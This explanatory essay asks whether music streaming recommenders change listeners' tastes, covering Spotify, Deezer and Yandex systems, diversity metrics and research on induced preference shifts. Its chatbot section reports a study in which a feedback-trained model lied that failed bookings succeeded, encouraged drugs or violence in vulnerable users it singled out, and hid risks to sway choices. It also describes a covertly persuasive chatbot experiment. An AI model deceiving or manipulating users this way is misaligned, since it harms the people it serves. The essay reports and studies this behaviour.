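# Do music streaming recommenders change what people like? The evidence, and how preference change can be measured

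## How music recommenders work and what a change of taste would be

Music streaming services offer tens of millions of songs, far more than anyone could look through, so they also choose songs for people. They do this with a recommender, a system that selects or orders items for a user using predictions learned from past behaviour. Recommenders fill the personalised playlists, radio stations and home screens where much listening starts on Spotify, the French service Deezer and the Russian service Yandex Music. In *Yambda-5B*, Ploshkin, Baikalov and colleagues (2025) released the listening records of a million Yandex Music users over about eleven months. Of the 4.65 billion listens in those records, 48.74 percent came from recommendations.

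A recommender changes what appears on people's screens and often what they play. Whether it also changes what they like is a separate question, and harder to test. The answer matters in practice because services judge recommenders by the listening that follows. If recommendations shape taste, a service is scoring its system against preferences that the system helped to form.

### From one play to the next recommendation

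Music recommenders start with a log of what people play. For each play, Yandex Music records the song, the artist, the track's length, the fraction played, whether the listener pressed "like", and whether the listener chose the song or the service recommended it. The *Sona Technical Report* (2026), an unusually full account by Yandex engineers of a new recommender for the service, gives these details. Other companies log similar data. Spotify lists searching, listening, skipping and saving as actions that feed a user's "taste profile", the company's running interpretation of what that user likes.

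Software then turns each song into a vector, a list of numbers that places it at a point in a space, with related songs close together. *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) describes how Spotify did this with more than 850 million playlists, most of them made by users. Spotify used word2vec, a language-processing method, and treated each playlist as a document and each song as a word. The method gave each song 40 numbers and adjusted them to get better at guessing a missing song from the songs around it. Good guesses require similar numbers for songs that share many playlists, so those songs end up near each other. A user's position is the average of the vectors of the songs they have played. Someone who listens to rock is therefore in the rock region, and a few weeks of listening to jazz would move them towards the jazz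 region.

More recent systems use richer inputs. *Generalized User Representations for Transfer Learning* (2024), also from Spotify, describes a system that adds vectors computed from the sound of each track and compresses the information about a user into a single vector. The Yandex model takes as input up to 8,192 of a user's past events, in order, instead of an average.

With songs and users in numerical form, a model can predict what a given person will do with a given song. Engineers call the quantity they train or tune a recommender to raise its objective. For one Spotify ranker that Anderson and colleagues describe, the objective was song completion: the model learned from 6 million pairs of users and songs to estimate how likely a listener was to let a song play through. Yandex uses a scale of four outcomes, with a like above a play, a play above a skip, and a skip above a dislike.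 Its engineers take two songs that the service recommended one after the other and that drew different responses. If song $i$ drew the better response and song $j$ the worse one, the training penalty is

$$-\ln \sigma(\text{score}_i - \text{score}_j), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

When the model gives both songs the same score, the penalty is 0.69. When it puts the better-received song two points ahead, the penalty falls to 0.13. Training on many such pairs pushes the scores towards the order in which people responded. (Yandex does this with a large "teacher" model and then trains the smaller model that serves listeners to reproduce the teacher's scores.)

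The recommender scores candidate songs for a listener, sorts them by score and offers those at the top. Prediction is seldom the only influence on what is offered. Spotify's editors also compile playlists by hand. Under a programme called Discovery Mode, an artist or label can mark a song as a priority, which makes it more likely to appear in personalised sessions, and Spotify takes a commission on those streams.

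The service logs whether the listener plays or skips the recommended songs and uses the log as training data, so its recommendations affect the data it later learns from. At Yandex, the median time between a listening event and an updated model trained on it is 45 minutes.

The Yandex system shows how much a recommender can learn from its own output. The pairs that teach the ranking come only from songs that the service recommended, so a song it never recommends gets no grade. To build the map of songs, which places similar songs close together, the engineers used 220 to 240 million pairs of songs that the existing recommender had served together, and only 20 million pairs that stood out because people listened to both. If the old system often served a certain jazz trio next to rock bands, the trio will sit closer to rock on the new map. The engineers deliberately keep traffic from the model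 in regular use in the training data, but they exclude traffic from experimental models because it "would otherwise close a feedback loop".

In a seven-day test on smart speakers, Yandex's new recommender raised total listening time by 6.30 percent and likes by 11.42 percent over the system it was meant to replace. Yandex wanted to test it for several months before giving it to all users. A week of extra listening is good evidence that the new model better predicts what people will keep playing, but it doesn't show whether their taste changed.

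### Organic and programmed listening

Anderson and colleagues divide plays by who picked the song. Organic listening covers plays that the user started from search, a library or a user-made playlist. Programmed listening covers plays whose songs the service chose, through personalised playlists, radio or editorial playlists. The researchers then compare the two kinds of listening across more than 100 million Spotify users. The division is imperfect. For example, a play that starts from a search counts as organic because the user typed the query, even though an algorithm ranked the results.

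*Follow the guides* (Villermet, Poiroux and colleagues, 2021) splits the programmed part further, into songs picked by an algorithm and songs picked by Deezer's editors. It followed 8,639 paying subscribers in France through 2019 and found that they differed a great deal in how much guidance they took. In the largest group, 62 percent of the sample, the typical member chose 94 percent of plays themselves. In another group, 11 percent of the sample, algorithms picked 58 percent of the typical member's plays, so an average over all users describes neither group well.

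Recommenders can influence organic plays as well as programmed ones. Songs cross from one category to the other, as Villermet and colleagues point out. If a listener hears a song on algorithmic radio, saves it to a playlist and plays it from there forty times, the log holds one programmed play and forty organic ones, though the recommender contributed to them all. *Beyond the past* (Tran, Sguerra and colleagues, 2025) builds a Deezer dataset from user-selected plays alone, partly to reduce the bias that recommendations introduce and partly because actively chosen plays are better evidence of intent. Both reasons are sensible for predicting the next session, but such plays are not a reliable record of what people would listen to without a recommender.

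### Why a play is an imperfect sign of liking

Services treat recorded use (plays, completions, saves, return visits), usually called engagement, as a sign that the user is satisfied. Anderson and colleagues explicitly use streams as a proxy for satisfaction and skips as a proxy for dissatisfaction.

Plays are sometimes a poor proxy for taste. Spotify's *Exclude from Your Taste Profile* (2023) is an engineer's account of a feature prompted by their own unwanted recommendations. More than 30 percent of the engineer's listening was music to fall asleep to, so their weekly recommendations filled up with sleepy piano, though by day they played funk and upbeat electronic music. Colleagues had the same trouble with children's songs and workout tracks. People also play music for guests and share accounts. The feature lets users exclude a playlist from their profile, and more than 20 million had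 used it by October 2023. Spotify has since announced a test version of a tool that lets listeners view and correct their taste profile, which suggests the company sees that plays alone can misrepresent what people like.

Recording how much of each song played helps a little. *MusicRec* (2026) adds this fraction to separate strong engagement from "incidental exposure". But a song also plays to the end when the listener has left the room. The *Sona Technical Report* describes music listening as largely passive, a stream that runs while people attend to something else. When people listen this way, a completed song may mean only that nobody objected to it. Definitions of a "play" also differ. Deezer's researchers count one after 30 seconds, the usual threshold for paying royalties, while the benchmark that comes with the *Yambda-5B* data requires half the track.

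An explicit like is better evidence, but likes are rare: Ploshkin and colleagues recorded about one for every 52 listens. Likes and listening time also don't always rise together. In another of the Yandex tests, engineers tried three versions of a ranking that differed only in how much weight they gave to predicted likes. Listening time rose by 2.05 to 2.45 percent in all three, so by that measure alone they looked equally good. But likes showed no detectable change in the version that gave predicted likes no extra weight, and rose by 11.93 percent in the version that gave them the most.

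### Four reasons why listening changes

Suppose a woman has played only rock for years. In January her streaming service starts adding jazz to the music it plays after her albums end. By June a fifth of her plays are jazz. Has her taste changed?

Whether a recommender changes taste depends on what taste is. A workable definition of a preference is what a person would choose or enjoy if the options, the information and the prominence of each option were held fixed. They have to be held fixed because a recommender alters all three, and each can change what a person listens to without changing the preference.

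The simplest possible explanation for a change in listening is that the service offered different music. Suppose a listener has always preferred a certain jazz record to rock album A, and rock album A to rock album B. When the service offers the two rock albums, she plays A. When it offers A and the jazz record, she plays the jazz record. Her ranking is the same both times. Prominence can also change what she plays without changing her ranking, since music that starts automatically when an album ends has an advantage over music she would have to look for. If this explanation is right, her jazz listening should fade once the service returns to its old selection.

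She may instead have learned about music she would have enjoyed at any time in the past ten years. Perhaps she did not know it existed, or thought that jazz meant something else. There is good experimental evidence for this kind of effect, though it comes from films. *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment on MovieLens, a film-recommendation site. The researchers randomised which films were recommended to each user and asked users what they expected of films they had not watched. Recommendations raised viewing by more than exposure alone could explain. They also changed what users believed about the films, and those beliefs helped to explain what users went on to watch. It is uncertain how far this applies to songs. A song takes only about three minutes to play, so listeners can easily learn about it by hearing it, which makes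 the effects of exposure and information harder to separate than they are for films.

A listener who keeps playing jazz after the recommendations stop, and even searches for it by name, has not necessarily acquired a new taste. We would expect the same behavior if she had only learned from the recommendations that jazz exists.

Habit and convenience could also explain her jazz listening. By spring a jazz playlist sits at the top of her home screen, and she presses it when she starts to cook. She would be just as happy with rock, but choosing it would now take two more taps and a decision. This explanation is plausible because people replay music so often. In the Deezer sessions that Tran and colleagues set out to predict, which contained only songs that users had picked themselves, about 84 percent of the tracks were ones the user had played before. Supermarket shoppers similarly tend to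 buy the brand they bought last time. In *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*, Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010) show that this persistence remains after they flexibly account for shoppers' existing brand preferences. The earlier purchase may have changed the shopper's preference, but search costs or learning about brands could produce the same pattern. Records of purchases or plays are not enough on their own to distinguish these explanations.

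Last, her preference may really have changed. In January she didn't enjoy jazz, but after months of hearing it she does, perhaps because of the mere exposure effect, the tendency to like something more after encountering it repeatedly. If she were offered a rock album and a jazz album, both familiar and equally easy to play, she would now choose the jazz album, whereas in January she would have chosen the rock.

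Learning and a change in preference are sometimes hard to tell apart. Someone who "learns to hear" jazz has in one sense gained information and in another acquired a taste. One test is whether she would have enjoyed the record on a first attentive hearing before the recommendations began. If she would have, the recommender helped her find a taste she already had; otherwise, her taste changed.

Even then, the recommender may not be the cause, since she might have started dating a saxophonist. Judging a recommender requires the induced preference shift, which is the part of a change in preference that would not have happened without it. Let $p_1$ be the probability that she picks the jazz album in that even-handed choice after six months with the recommender, and $p_0$ the probability that she would have picked it after the same six months without one. The induced shift is $p_1 - p_0$. If dating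 the saxophonist would have brought her to 0.5 without the recommender, and she is now at 0.6, the induced shift is 0.1, however much her preference has changed since January. Nobody can observe $p_0$ for a single person, so an estimate needs a comparison group. It also needs a choice or rating in which menu, information and convenience cannot explain the difference between the groups. Most studies have listening logs but no such choice or rating.

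### Measuring variety and concentration

Researchers mostly measure how varied listening is instead of measuring preference. Individual diversity is how varied one person's listening is, between-user diversity is how much listening differs from person to person, and concentration is how much of all listening goes to a few songs or artists.

A common measure of individual diversity is Shannon entropy. If a share $s_c$ of a person's listening falls in category $c$, the entropy is

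$$H = -\sum_{c} s_c \ln s_c.$$

Someone who divides their listening time equally among four genres has an entropy of $\ln 4$, or 1.39. With shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent, entropy drops to 0.94, and with a single genre it is zero. Entropy does not measure how similar the categories are. Anderson and colleagues compare a listener who splits their plays between two Beatles songs with one who splits them between a funk song and a Gregorian chant. If each song counts as its own category, both listeners have the same entropy.

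The generalist-specialist score, which Anderson and colleagues adapted for music, uses the song vectors to deal with this. If a user plays song $j$, with vector $\vec{s}_j$, a total of $w_j$ times, the centre of that user's listening is the weighted average

$$\vec{\mu} = \frac{1}{\sum_j w_j}\sum_j w_j \vec{s}_j,$$

and the score is the average similarity of the songs to that centre:

$$GS = \frac{1}{\sum_j w_j}\sum_j w_j \, \frac{\vec{s}_j\cdot\vec{\mu}}{\lVert \vec{s}_j\rVert\,\lVert\vec{\mu}\rVert}.$$

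The fraction is the cosine of the angle between a song and the centre. A higher score means narrower listening. A person who plays only one song scores 1. A person who plays two songs equally often, with vectors of equal length at right angles, has a centre halfway between them, 45 degrees from each, and scores 0.71. If that person plays one of the songs three times as often as the other, the score rises to 0.79. On Spotify, the score had a correlation of −0.77 with the entropy of a user's genres, so users who are broad listeners by one measure are mostly broad listeners by the other.

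The score can change even when a listener's habits don't, because the vectors come from playlists. If people in general began to put jazz and rock on the same playlists, the vectors for the two genres would move closer together, and someone who listens to both would appear to have narrower taste. Researchers therefore use a fixed set of vectors for the whole period they study. Anderson and colleagues used vectors from the last day of their main dataset, and *Link Me Baby One More Time* (2024), a study of how music spreads between Spotify users, used vectors from the start of its period.

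For between-user diversity, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, compare each person with the average person. Write $\Gamma_j$ for the list of shares that user $j$ gives to each category and $\bar\Gamma$ for the average of those lists over all $n$ users. Their measure is

$$ID = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left[1-\cos(\Gamma_j,\bar\Gamma)\right]^2,$$

which is zero when everybody listens alike.

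Concentration usually appears as a Gini coefficient, the statistic economists use for inequality of income. Line the songs up from least to most played and plot the running share of all plays; the result is the Lorenz curve. The Gini coefficient is the area between that curve and the straight line of perfect equality, as a fraction of the whole area under the line. For $n$ songs with play counts $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and mean $\bar{x}$, this equals

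$$G = \frac{\sum_i\sum_j |x_i-x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}.$$

Four songs with equal plays give 0. Plays in the proportions 70, 10, 10 and 10 give 0.45.

These quantities can move in opposite directions, as an example from Holtz and colleagues shows. Four users each play one item. The first plays A, the second B, the third C and the fourth D. After a recommender is introduced, all four play both A and B. The table gives the values for this example, treating A to D as four categories with one song each and vectors at right angles to one another.

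| Measure | Before | After | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of each user | 0 | 0.69 | each person broader |
| Generalist-specialist score of each user | 1 | 0.71 | each person broader |
| Between-user diversity | 0.25 | 0 | people more alike |
| Gini coefficient over A, B, C and D | 0 | 0.50 | total more concentrated |

Each person now listens to a wider mix of songs, but nobody plays half the catalogue any more. On this small platform, the recommender has therefore increased diversity for each listener and reduced it across the catalogue. The Gini coefficient also depends on which songs are counted. If we leave out C and D because nobody plays them any more, the coefficient after the change is 0, which means perfect equality.

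None of these measures preference, because each is calculated from plays, which can change for any of the reasons that might explain the rock listener's jazz. Her entropy across the two genres rose from 0 to 0.50 when she went from all rock to four-fifths rock and one-fifth jazz. It would have risen by the same amount if the service had only changed her menu, if she had discovered a kind of music she would always have enjoyed, if she had got used to pressing the top playlist, or if she had come to love jazz. The measures can also miss a change. If she moves to four-fifths jazz and one-fifth rock over the following year, her entropy will still be 0.50.

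## Why a system scored on listening could gain by changing taste

A recommender could move the rock listener towards jazz without anyone at the service intending it. Its score depends on what people play, and so partly on what they like. If hearing music changes what people like, the recommender can raise its score either by finding songs that better fit the tastes listeners already have or by changing those tastes to ones that lead to more listening.

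Some tastes probably lead to more listening than others. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives two possible reasons. A service may have more content for some preferences than for others, and a strong preference for one type of content may lead to more engagement than a neutral one. In music, someone who came to love a genre with only forty recordings would soon run out. A new fan of ambient music might leave it on all day.

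Services score recommenders on later listening, and the Yandex tests show that a new recommender can change how much people listen. The weakest step in the argument is the claim that a recommender could raise its score by changing taste. Even if recommendations change taste, the change may be too small or too slow to affect the score, or the training method may be unable to exploit it.

### Two genres and forty plays

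Suppose each play has a value between 0 and 1 that measures both how much a listener enjoys it and how much it adds to the service's score. Genre A is worth 0.60 a play, however often she hears it. Genre B is worth 0.40 at first, but gains 0.02 with each hearing until it reaches 0.80. The service has to pick one genre and stay with it.

For the first 21 plays, the total value of $n$ plays of B is

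$$0.40n + 0.01n(n-1),$$

against $0.60n$ for A. After 20 plays A is ahead by 12.0 to 11.8. The totals are equal at 21 plays, and after 40 plays B has won by 27.8 to 24.0.

The winner therefore depends on the length of the test. Engineers who stopped after 20 plays would choose A and conclude that this listener doesn't much care for B. From the 12th play onwards, she enjoys each play of B more than she would have enjoyed a play of A, but the weak early plays still keep B's total below A's when the test ends. Engineers could avoid this mistake even in a short test by plotting the value of B play by play, which would show it climbing, instead of relying on a single average for the whole test.

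Even a longer test leaves open which of her preferences should count. The figure of 27.8 is based on her taste at the time of each play. By her taste at the start, every play of B is worth 0.40, and A wins over the 40 plays by 24 to 16. By her taste at the end, every play of B is worth 0.80, and B wins by 32 to 24. More data cannot settle which total the service should maximise, because all three describe the same 40 plays.

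### Side effects and incentives

A ranking that always picks the song with the highest value on the next play will never pick B, because 0.40 is less than 0.60. Researchers call such a ranking myopic, or short-sighted. The Spotify ranker that learned to predict song completions is myopic in this sense.

A short-sighted ranking can still change taste. Suppose another listener values rock at 0.52 and jazz at 0.50, and each hearing of either genre adds 0.01 to its value. The ranking plays rock 20 times, which raises rock to 0.72 and leaves jazz at 0.50. Ten plays of each would have raised them to 0.62 and 0.60. The recommender has turned a slight preference into a clear one. This is a side effect, because the ranking's score for each play does not include the play's effect on her later taste.

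Reinforcement learning, by contrast, trains a system by trial and error to raise the total reward over many steps, so later listening counts towards the value of an early recommendation. With a horizon of 40 plays, such a system would learn to choose B, because it would lose 1.10 over the first ten plays but more than recover it later. It could learn this without a programmed concept of taste, as long as listeners who heard a lot of B early on went on to complete more songs. This kind of training is becoming more common. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2022 that YouTube and Meta were among the companies leading research on it.

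Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, prove a general version of the point. They represent everything that affects a person's evaluations, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, as a state $\theta$ that can change over time. A recommender that maximises engagement over a horizon of $H$ steps is roughly maximising

$$v_{\theta_1}(1) + v_{\theta_2}(2) + \dots + v_{\theta_H}(H),$$

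where $v_{\theta_t}(t)$ is the value that the person, as they are at step $t$, puts on what happens at that step. Their theorem covers a person with two possible states, where a particular action moves the person from one to the other for good. If the best average reward after the change exceeds the best average reward without it, then over a long enough horizon every optimal strategy makes the change. The cost of moving the person comes once and the gain comes at every step afterwards.

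In their example, a man called Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. The system loses 100 points the first time it shows him one, but this turns him into a believer, and it earns 100 points for each one after that. Over more than two steps, the system scores highest by converting him.

Keeping recommenders short-sighted removes some incentives to influence people but leaves others. Clickbait, for example, gets a click now but leaves people disillusioned with the recommendations, an effect that appears only over a longer horizon. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

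An incentive may also have no effect. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study cases in which an algorithm changes the distribution of its future inputs, for example by changing who uses a service or what its users like. They call an incentive present if such a change would improve performance, and hidden if the learning method behaves as though it did not exist. Training on one play at a time should hide the incentive to play B. Even if a different training method reveals the incentive, the system may not act on it, perhaps because the effect on listeners is too hard to learn from the data.

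### Slow tastes and short tests

In *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026), the economist Samsun Knight says that Spotify found songs he loved and then kept recommending them until he could not stand them. His 2026 article *Engagement-based curation and the evolution of taste* models mathematically how a well-resourced service could get stuck in this pattern.

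The model starts from a 1988 proposal by the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy that exposure to a good can build up a stock of "consumption capital", which makes the good more enjoyable in future. For example, someone who has heard a lot of opera enjoys the next opera more. Knight explains in *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job* (2026) that more familiarity is always better in their model. In his own version, enjoyment follows an inverted U, rising as a style becomes familiar and falling once the listener has heard too much of it. Genre B in the example above has only the rising half of this curve.

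The psychological evidence supports the curve, though the test is lenient. *Discovery Dynamics* (2022) cites a review of a century of research on musical preference, which found that 50 of 57 studies fitted an inverted U or one side of it, so a study in which liking only rose would count as support.

Knight then adds a curator, human or algorithmic, that picks content to maximise engagement, and he shows two ways it can go wrong. One is planning over too short a period. Platforms generally run tests for weeks or months, while people may take years to appreciate a genre. Even a curator with a perfect model of the curve will play too little unfamiliar music if its test ends before listeners come to appreciate it.

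The other mistake is to treat engagement as a measure of fixed quality. A listener might engage with a song a lot because it is excellent or only because she already knows the style, and she might engage little with another because it is bad or because she hasn't heard enough of its kind. A curator that ignores familiarity attributes all of these differences to the music, including those caused by its own past choices.

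Such a curator can settle into what Knight calls a self-confirming equilibrium, in which its predictions are accurate as long as it keeps behaving the same way. Suppose a great genre is worth 0.80 a play after a month's rest but 0.50 when the service plays it constantly, and a mediocre genre is always worth 0.45. The service has been playing the great genre every month, so it predicts 0.50, and the listener's response is 0.50. When it occasionally tries the mediocre genre, the response is 0.45, also as predicted. Because both predictions are accurate, they give the engineers no reason to change anything. Yet alternating the two genres monthly would have averaged about 0.63 a play. In the model, the rate at which such a curator tries unfamiliar content eventually falls to zero.

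In Knight's model, a less accurate recommender can therefore leave listeners better off. As prediction noise increases, long-run welfare first rises and then falls. With no noise, the recommender plays a few favourites too often. With some noise, it makes mistakes that give listeners a break from those favourites and time to start liking unfamiliar music. With too much, it loses useful information about what people like. Knight checked the mathematics with simulations of 1,000 trials, and the benefit of noise was clearer with three or more kinds of content than with two.

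The result depends on strong assumptions. Enjoyment must rise and fall with exposure to a whole style and recover with rest. The curator must control much of what people hear, and it must either plan over too short a period or treat familiarity as quality. Noise helps because it provides some of the exploration that the curator should have done on purpose. If a curator already accounted for how tastes develop and planned over decades, noise would only make its choices worse. Knight's advice therefore goes beyond adding errors to running longer tests, modeling familiarity as something the service produces, and committing to more exploration than looks best in a single test.

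Knight's main example is hip-hop. He imagines a recommender that controls all music discovery in 1978. It tries early hip-hop on disco and funk fans, records low engagement and drops the genre before anyone has learned to like it. But Knight also says that human gatekeepers ignored hip-hop for years, and that it took two decades to become America's top-selling genre. It survived because listeners had other ways to hear it. Many listeners still have other ways to find music, and a model in which the curator controls exposure doesn't fit them well. Many Deezer subscribers, for example, choose nearly all their music themselves.

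### Choosing whose preferences count

Longer tests would fix much of what Knight describes, but a service would still have to decide whether to score the 40 plays of genre B by the listener's taste at the start, at each moment or at the end. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives for an AI system whose users' preferences can change, and found a serious weakness in each.

| Objective | What the system maximises | Main weakness |
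|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Value by the person's preferences at each moment | Rewards changing people when the change pays |
| Final | Value of the whole history by their last preferences | Ignores any earlier objection to the change |
| Initial | Value by their starting preferences | Can lock those preferences in |
| Natural shifts | Value by the preferences they would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on those preferences |
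| Constrained real-time | Real-time value, provided preferences develop as they would have without the system | May rule out nearly everything except doing nothing |
| Myopic | Value of the next step | Still rewards clickbait, and gives up long-term planning |
| Privileged | Value by one set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to make that choice |
| Unambiguous desirability | An efficient strategy that every reachable set of preferences rates at least as highly as inaction | Inaction may be the only one |

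Suppose the listener would play genre A if the service did nothing. Scoring by her initial preferences would then keep her on A. So would unambiguous desirability, because by her starting taste, 40 plays of B are worth 16 and 40 plays of A are worth 24. Both rules would stop a system from turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, but they would also stop a music service from introducing this listener to a genre she would come to enjoy more than anything she plays now.

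The mathematics alone cannot distinguish the two cases. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story attached to the same numbers can make objectionable influence look desirable. Most people would be glad to have acquired a taste for jazz, and few would think their former self should have been able to prevent it. Bob's case is worse because of what he came to believe and how he came to believe it, and a total of rewards includes neither.

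Even the initial-preferences rule does not reliably prevent influence. The paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike being one. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was unhappy.

### What simulated users can and cannot show

Researchers cannot observe a real listener's preferences directly, so they have mostly tested these ideas on simulated users, whose preferences they can look up. The results depend heavily on what the researchers assume about those preferences.

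In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017), Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt simulated communities of 100 users whose tastes never changed, so each item had a fixed value to each user. On average, users knew 98 percent of an item's value to them before choosing it. They favoured items they expected to like and items near the top of the list. The researchers compared four standard types of recommender with a random one and an ideal one that ranked items by their true value to the user.

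The researchers measured how alike users became by pairing similar users and dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number either had chosen. When a recommender trained only once, users became slightly more alike and then drifted back. When the four standard recommenders retrained every round on choices they had already influenced, they all made users more alike than the ideal recommender did, without a matching gain in value. Users who got less value from the system had generally become more like their nearest neighbour.

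The simulation leaves out much of what people do with music. For example, each user consumes an item at most once, whereas most music listening is replaying. But it shows that a feedback loop can make behaviour more uniform without changing anyone's preferences. So if listeners' logs grow more alike after a service introduces a recommender, that does not prove their tastes have changed.

In other simulations, users change because the researchers wrote that into the rules. On the news site that Krueger and colleagues simulated, for example, showing a topic always raises the user's interest in it. *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (Rossi, Polderman and Frasca, 2018) similarly models a reader whose opinion responds to the articles that a click-maximising news site recommends. Personalised recommendations made more extreme opinions more likely, and the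 strength of this effect was related to how effective the recommender was. These models can't show whether real readers respond this way, but they are useful for comparing how different recommenders would affect people who did.

Krueger and colleagues compared training methods. In one of their simplest tests, a program has to predict two random numbers that each average zero, so zero is the best guess for both. But a guess above 0.5 for one of the numbers makes the other easier to predict next time. Programs trained in the ordinary way almost never learned to do this. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the programs often learned to guess above 0.5, which made their current prediction worse but later ones easier.

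On the simulated news site, population-based training improved accuracy and made users' interests drift faster and further. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60 percent, which suggests a system has to be fairly accurate before it can exploit the incentive. A remedy that rotated programs through separate copies of their environment worked in the simple tests but not on the news site.

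Something similar could happen at a music service. Engineers try several versions of a recommender and keep the one that produces the most listening. Each version may optimize only for the next play. But if the tests run long enough for changes in taste to affect how much people listen, the engineers will tend to keep versions that happen to change taste in ways that increase listening. A company that never used reinforcement learning could therefore still end up with a recommender that shifts taste.

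Carroll and colleagues (2022) used a simulation to test how much a long horizon adds. It represents each preference as an angle on a circle, and all users start near 130 degrees. Users whose preferences lie in two other regions of the circle choose more predictably, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. The simulated users also adopt "convenient" preferences, an assumption from economic theory. At each step, they weigh their current preferences against ones that would bring them more enjoyment from what they expect the service to offer.

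The researchers trained a short-sighted recommender, a long-horizon one, and a long-horizon one with a penalty for shifting users' preferences. They scored each in three ways. The table gives average totals over 1,000 simulated histories.

| Engagement valued by | Short-sighted | Long-horizon | Long-horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Starting preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
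| Preferences under a random recommender | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender easily scored highest on ordinary engagement. It drove most users into one region of the circle, where their choices had slightly negative value when judged by their starting preferences. This is the same reversal as in the two-genre example. The short-sighted recommender moved users in the same direction, but less. The penalty reduced the long-horizon recommender's engagement by about 30 percent and kept users much closer to where they would otherwise have been.

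The researchers chose the setup so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to change taste, and they say that real settings may lack this property. The result shows that the mechanism can work under suitable conditions, but not how common those conditions are. Other psychological assumptions could give different results. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) discusses both mere exposure and hedonic adaptation, in which pleasure fades as people get used to its source. Repeating a genre would strengthen a listener's taste for it under mere exposure but weaken it under hedonic adaptation.

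Carroll and colleagues also wanted a method that a service could use before releasing a new recommender. They trained a model on past recommendations and choices to infer the preferences behind each choice, then used it to predict how preferences would develop under a different recommender. In the simulation, the method ranked the penalised and unpenalised systems correctly but rated the unpenalised one too favourably.

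To use this on real listeners, a service would need a correct formula for how preferences turn into choices. If the formula left out the convenience of a playlist at the top of the home screen, the service could mistake habit for a change in taste. It would also need a baseline for listening without a recommender. The researchers approximate this with a random recommender, but a listener without a recommender searches, asks friends and replays her albums rather than hearing random songs.

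### Evidence from chatbots

Experiments on language models come closest to directly testing whether training a system on users' reactions leads it to influence them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) further trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained chatbot, on approval and disapproval from users simulated by other language models. In most settings, the chatbot's behaviour was almost entirely unproblematic at first, but within a few rounds of training it learned harmful ways to win approval. When a booking tool failed, it told the user that the booking had succeeded. In therapy-style conversations, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence.

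In one version of the therapy setting, only 2 percent of users would reward such encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The harm would barely show in an average over all users.

Much of this is closer to pandering than to changing anyone. The therapy users already wanted encouragement, and the chatbot learned to supply it. In another setting, which is closer to the argument about taste, a user who is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, asks for advice. If the user goes ahead, the simulation gives them a good experience, and they rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which greatly increased the share of users who went ahead. Here the system gained by changing what the user did next. The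 researchers acknowledge that the setup is unrealistic, and the conversations were only two turns long. When they tried horizons of up to ten steps, training was unstable and harmful behaviour did not clearly increase.

They also tried to prevent the harm by having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead. A music service that penalised one visible sign of influence, such as narrower listening, could run into a similar problem.

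All of these users were simulated, and real people may be harder to move. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned some of them to a version instructed to argue covertly against the user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject could come up without arousing suspicion. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point, compared with 0.36 standard deviations for a single openly persuasive conversation.

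Intending to influence people and having access to them for two months were therefore not enough to produce a large effect. A recommender is in some ways at a disadvantage to the covert chatbot, because it cannot argue for jazz. But it can play someone jazz every day, while the chatbot had to wait for a suitable topic. Political opinions may also respond to argument in a way that musical tastes do not. The experiment is a good reason to doubt that influence is easy, but it is weaker evidence about how much repeated listening can change taste.

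### Predictions for music services

A music service could test several parts of the argument by randomly assigning people to different recommenders and then moving everyone to the same one. If recommendations change taste, the groups should still choose differently after some time with the shared recommender. Lasting knowledge or habits could also explain that difference, but a change in taste should still appear in an even-handed choice. If people's tastes are as fixed as those of Chaney's simulated users, the groups should not differ in that choice.

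Knight's account predicts that listeners will respond poorly to an unfamiliar genre at first and better over months of moderate exposure. A recommender that explores more should therefore score worse than others in a short test but better in a long one. If its early deficit never shrinks, either people are not acquiring the taste or the service is choosing the wrong music to explore. The model also predicts that listeners will tire of a heavily promoted genre and enjoy it again after a break. Dolan mentions a proposal to compare how quickly people tire of a genre under personalised recommendations and under more random, human-curated ones. Random assignment would matter because people who choose to rely on algorithms may differ from others in how fast they get bored.

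Showing that a recommender has an incentive to change taste requires comparing objectives. A service could randomly give some users a recommender that maximises the chance they finish the next track, and others one that maximises their listening over several months. If the second recommender gains by changing taste, its users' preferences should shift more than the other group's, and towards music that leads to more listening. If it increases listening but preferences change similarly in both groups, the extra listening came from serving existing tastes better.

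## The Spotify podcast experiment

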